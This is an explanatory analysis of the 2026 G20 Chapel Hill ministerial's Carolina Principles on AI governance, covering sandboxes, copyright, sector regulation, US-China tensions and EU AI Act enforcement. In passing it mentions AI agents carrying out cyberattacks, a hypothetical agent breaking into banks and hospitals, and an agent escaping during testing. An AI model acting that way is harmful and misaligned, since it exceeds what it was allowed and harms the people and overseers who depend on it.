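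G20 leaders had addressed the risks of AI more directly at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, which the United States boycotted. According to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline international summits addressing artificial intelligence*, their declaration linked the safe development of AI to human rights, transparency, regulation and ethics. That declaration was also non-binding, and it did not prevent the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026. The ministers in Chapel Hill wrote less about the danger than the leaders had, even though they had more evidence of it.

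The clauses on testing partly answer Hassabis's request. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company can try a product with real users while the regulator relaxes some rules. Under II.4, governments aim to use what they learn from sandboxes when they revise regulations. Sandboxes would work well for an AI tax adviser, whose mistakes a regulator can find and correct, but badly for a model that can attack computer networks, because it has to be tested before it has access to real users or real networks.

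### Copyright

The passage on copyright mainly records a disagreement. AI companies train models on books, articles and images, often without permission, and authors are suing many of them. Some countries' laws emphasize consent, while others have exceptions that may allow training, such as fair use in the United States. The ministers mentioned both "prior and express consent" and "limitations and exceptions to copyright", and left the question to each member's own legal processes. They also recognized the importance of "fair and appropriate remuneration" without saying who should pay whom. Neither AI companies nor authors could use much of the passage in court.

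### The case for the principles and the case against

The best argument for the principles is that most harm from AI will happen in fields that existing regulators already understand. A medical regulator knows how a missed tumor harms a patient. A new AI agency would have to learn medicine, lending, aviation and farming, and would compete with AI companies for the few people who understand the models. Companies would have to satisfy two authorities, which is hardest for small ones. Rules about outcomes also tend to last longer than rules about a particular technology. For example, a ban on misleading customers applied to Air Canada's chatbot as well as its human staff.

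Business groups welcomed the approach. In *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Ministerial Focus on Innovation and Prosperity* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's policy chief, Neil Bradley, called collaboration with governments essential for "sensible regulatory frameworks". His request for suitable rules was more moderate than Musk's request for an environment relatively free of them. Supporters can also point out that China, Russia, the EU and the United States rarely agree on any text about technology. In February 2025, for example, the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement.

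Critics can reply that existing regulators each see only part of the problem. TechRepublic's article argued that the consensus shifts the burden onto agencies poorly equipped for autonomous systems. If an AI agent broke into a software company and used the company's product to get into banks, hospitals and power stations, the bank regulator, the health ministry and the energy regulator would each investigate their own victims. Perhaps nobody would have the authority to examine the model.

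The G20's finance ministers heard a warning of this kind the same week in Asheville, also in North Carolina. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the chair of the Financial Stability Board told them AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The G20 created the board, which makes the board an awkward example for anyone who thinks governments should not build new institutions for AI.

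Each argument is sound for a different part of AI. For uses in lending, medicine or hiring, the principles are mostly good advice, and many countries were already following it. For the most capable models, there is often no suitable sector regulator, and the escape of an agent during testing falls into the sort of gap that III.2 describes. The weakness of the principles is that governments could read them as a reason to do nothing about that gap, although the wording does not require this.

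### Why so many governments could agree

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "all 20 countries" had agreed. The G20 has 21 members, counting the European Union and the African Union, so he may have been speaking loosely. But Trump had announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 G20, and both texts are written on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", a phrase that would fit a meeting with a member missing.

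The ministers secured such wide agreement with a text that requires little of countries, which could sign it without changing any law. Lutnick said that countries sometimes stay out of a consensus to make a point, but that this time they had "addressed the topics on the table".

China is the clearest example of this. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. That is about as far from "default legal" as any large country has gone. Its science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, led the delegation in Chapel Hill, and Kratsios called their meeting "great". Beijing could easily accept the clauses on national sovereignty and domestic technological capabilities. It may have liked the passages on trade secrets and forced technology transfer less, since these are old American complaints about China,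 but the statement names no country.

The agreement did not end the rivalry between the United States and China. In the same week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster called leading American AI models "distorted" and criticized Anthropic for withholding its most powerful ones from China. Nine days after the meeting, the Chinese state portal China.com.cn published an opinion article by 申 (2026), *卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* ("The Carolina Principles hide selfish American calculations"). The article is not an official withdrawal from the agreement. Before the ministers met, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) had discussed how the two countries were moving apart at international AI meetings during the summer.

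Canada and Britain wanted more attention to the public. The Canadian delegation planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety", Rozen reported. Britain's science minister, Chris McDonald, had pointed out that company heads do not have a government's responsibilities, and public trust depends partly on someone carrying them out. In clause III.8, members aim to build trust through digital literacy programs and training, which could help people who find AI confusing but will do little for those who understand it well enough and doubt that anyone outside the companies is checking it.

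The American position was itself unsettled. Lutnick's department and Kratsios's office were reportedly rivals, and one person familiar with the administration's thinking described Kratsios's office to Axios as a shop of "thinkers" without regulatory powers. Sources also disagreed about why Musk appeared by video instead of in person. One blamed poor coordination, while another said he had chosen video weeks before. Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team." The two men are not reported to have disagreed about the wording of the principles, so the rivalry seems to have been mainly about who controls policy at home.

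Other governments were being urged to follow an American approach that was still unfinished. The administration did not plan to publish its framework for pre-release reviews of advanced AI models. In III.3, members aim to make the path to approval "clear, stable, transparent, evidence-based, and predictable", but a company can hardly predict the result of a review, even a voluntary one, if its framework is secret.

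### Europe's enforcement in the same week

While the American hosts were recommending restraint, the European Commission was starting to use its powers under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce its risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

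On 1 September, the day Musk criticized European regulation, the Commission announced that it had sent requests for information to dozens of companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported on 26 August that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, so they were not a direct response to the meeting. The requests followed hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

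The Commission uses requests for information to find out what developers are doing. A request does not mean that it has found a violation, and the answers could lead to an investigation, an order to change something or no action. The Commission did not have to prove that any of the 30 companies had hurt someone before asking about their safety measures.

ChatGPT's new status as a very large search engine comes from a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers risks from large online services, such as the spread of illegal content. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover how developers build and test them. The Commission therefore oversees OpenAI under both laws. An American critic could call this the duplication that III.2 warns against, though the two laws mostly impose different requirements.

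Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, saw no conflict between signing the principles and enforcing European law. She told Axios that the difference from the United States was not "so like black and white", because American safeguards often come from court cases and state laws (*EU tech chief*, 2026). She also said that the EU was working on a plan to test models before deployment and give trusted partners early access, and was discussing it with G7 countries. Such a plan would be much closer to what Hassabis requested than anything in the Chapel Hill texts.

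Virkkunen is right that the two systems often address similar concerns, though American courts usually act later than European rules do. American reviews of models before release are an exception, so for the most capable models, American policy was already closer to European policy in practice than the speeches in Chapel Hill suggested.

### Before the leaders' summit

As of 5 December, the ministers had adopted the texts but the heads of government had not. Britain published the statement on 4 September as *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) and described it as agreed by the ministers who met in North Carolina. The Carolina Principles are due to go to the heads of government for formal adoption in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

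Adoption by the leaders would give the principles more political weight and make it harder for a government to dismiss them as the work of its commerce ministry, but it would not make them binding. In 2019, ministers meeting in Japan agreed on the G20 AI Principles, and a few weeks later the leaders welcomed them in Osaka and attached them to their declaration. Countries still wrote very different AI laws afterward.

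The leaders will probably endorse the new principles too, because every delegation has already accepted them and endorsement requires almost nothing of them. They could also mention testing or the containment of AI agents, which the ministers left out. The attacks by AI agents that companies disclosed in September, and the safety commitments that American developers accepted later that month, would give them a reason to do so. But the host has shown little interest in putting either topic in a G20 text, and any member can block an addition.

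Britain will have the next chance to seek a global AI agreement when it holds the G20 presidency. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham wants such an agreement and has presented Britain as an honest broker for it. The Carolina Principles would not prevent this, since they allow "engagement in international discussions" and support voluntary cooperation. But Burnham has proposed independent monitoring of AI developers, which would require the United States and China to let outsiders examine their most valuable companies. Neither government agreed to anything like that in Chapel Hill.
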